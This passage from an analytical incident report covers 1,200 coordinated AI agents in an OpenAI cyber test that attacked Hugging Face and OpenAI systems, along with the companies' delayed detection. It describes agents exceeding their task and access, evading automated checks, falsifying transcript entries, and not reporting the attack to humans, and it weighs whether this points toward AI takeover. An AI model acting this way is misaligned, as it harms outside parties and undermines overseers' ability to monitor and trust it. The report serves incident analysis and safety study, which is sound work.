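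Some agents put their own task first. One agent proposed a type of experiment, then cancelled its own version minutes before finishing because it judged the risk of failing too high. But Wijk and colleagues saw no agents try to benefit from the others' work without contributing, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly.

Very few agents held back on ethical grounds, though many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another stayed in the attack but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to data. Another vetoed the plan as manipulation of a real person, and the first accepted the veto.

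No agent reported the attack to a human. In about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of an agent considering it. This gives a first rough indication of how often copies defect. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 0.25% chance of reporting, the chance of no reports would have been only 5%, so the true rate was probably lower. But the agents' decisions were not independent, and some saw no easy way to reach a person. The agents might also have reacted differently to a plan to seize power than to cheating on a test.

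Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents, working together, reached some milestones that one long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some experiments required a second agent to receive the results. But the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination advanced the agents' goal and how much distracted them from it. The agents already had what they needed to pass the test after the first few hours, so the later days of joint work were largely unnecessary for that purpose.

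### When the two companies noticed

People had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. The two companies did not realise until July 20 that they were investigating the same event.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert led responders at OpenAI to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop |
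| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity made a shared system fail, and responders found that agents had taken control of it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after making repairs |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to another ExploitGym run |
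| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, informed Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

Hugging Face recognised the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses AI to sort through security records, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. It dated the discovery only to "earlier this week", in a week that began on Monday, July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts about 17,600 recorded actions by the agents over five days, 7,677 of them on Saturday, July 11, so the busiest day had passed before the agents lost their access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

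OpenAI took longer to connect its agents with the attack, although they were running on its own systems. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its data. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible, because Hugging Face had already cancelled some of the credentials in response to the attack.

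The number of agents seems to have mattered for only one of these discoveries. On July 4, the amount of activity overloaded a shared system, which led to an investigation. The July 19 alert was about unusual account activity, and Hugging Face described a combination of signals but did not say that their volume revealed the attack.

Attacking several targets also made the agents more likely to be discovered. The July 19 alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but the resulting investigation uncovered both attacks. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down almost all work with the internal model's family, including agents that had nothing to do with the attack. It found and stopped one remaining version on July 29, so the discovery of one group's actions ended the runs of every copy.

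The warnings before July 19 did not stop the agents for long. OpenAI's incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July, and the tests restarted two days after responders found the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs the company missed or failed to act on. Because the interruption was so short, such discoveries would hardly count in the earlier calculation of the exposure ceiling.

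The agents' behaviour also makes it hard to apply this timeline to a takeover attempt. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to evade automated checks but very little reasoning about avoiding human notice. An AI seeking power would presumably try harder to stay hidden. The test also ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products, which made conditions unusually favourable to the agents. OpenAI reports that an automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

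### Gaps in the evidence

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the records that Wijk and colleagues reviewed came from the last week of that period. The investigation therefore did not cover the message boards of May or the agents' further attacks on OpenAI's own systems up to July 19. The investigators' remit also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the account of what the company noticed comes mainly from its own report. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' text, but they say the removals did not affect their conclusions except where noted.

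The investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board from July 7 to 13. That was far too much to read, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to summarize it. The summarizing agents made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' point of view. The investigators checked samples and caught no deliberate deception, but they can't rule it out. They also warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were, which matters most for the unity premise.

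Some of the original records are also unreliable, because agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits to examine the material, which is more than the rough estimate above for the attack itself.

### A warning or an unusual accident

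Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives the most alarming interpretation. Writing in a personal capacity, she says she expected a few agents trying to steal answers and instead found 1,200 working together, some risking their own success for the group. She thinks the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. She expects capabilities to advance very quickly over the following six months and is not sure there will be another warning before it is too late.

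OpenAI agrees that the agents were misaligned, meaning that they acted against its intentions, but calls the attack an outlier. It attributes the attack to a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages between agents that drew them away from their tasks. It reports that attacks on infrastructure during the test became over 100 times less likely when the agents ran with the software and instructions it uses for customers. This suggests that the setup mattered a great deal, but the result is preliminary and OpenAI produced it after the attack.

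The claim that the combination was rare is less convincing, because more than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, and agents had been setting up message boards since May. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised boards have also appeared in incidents at other companies.

Others put less weight on the agents' motives. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The security advisory firm IANS treats the attack mainly as a failure of monitoring and response, as the title of its *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) indicates. Neither view contradicts Cotra's concern about what the agents could do. If harmless motives and ordinary lapses in monitoring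 were enough for an attack on this scale, that is also a reason for concern.

Cotra's "50%" is a subjective estimate, and its meaning depends on how hard the remaining steps are. The agents had no known aim beyond the test and no secure hardware of their own, and they made little effort to hide from people. Training might accidentally give agents a broader aim. OpenAI found that cheating increased and unauthorised communication became more serious during the training runs behind the internal model, partly because both earned rewards. Further training of this kind could strengthen these habits, but a habit of cheating to pass tests still falls short of a lasting aim to gain power.
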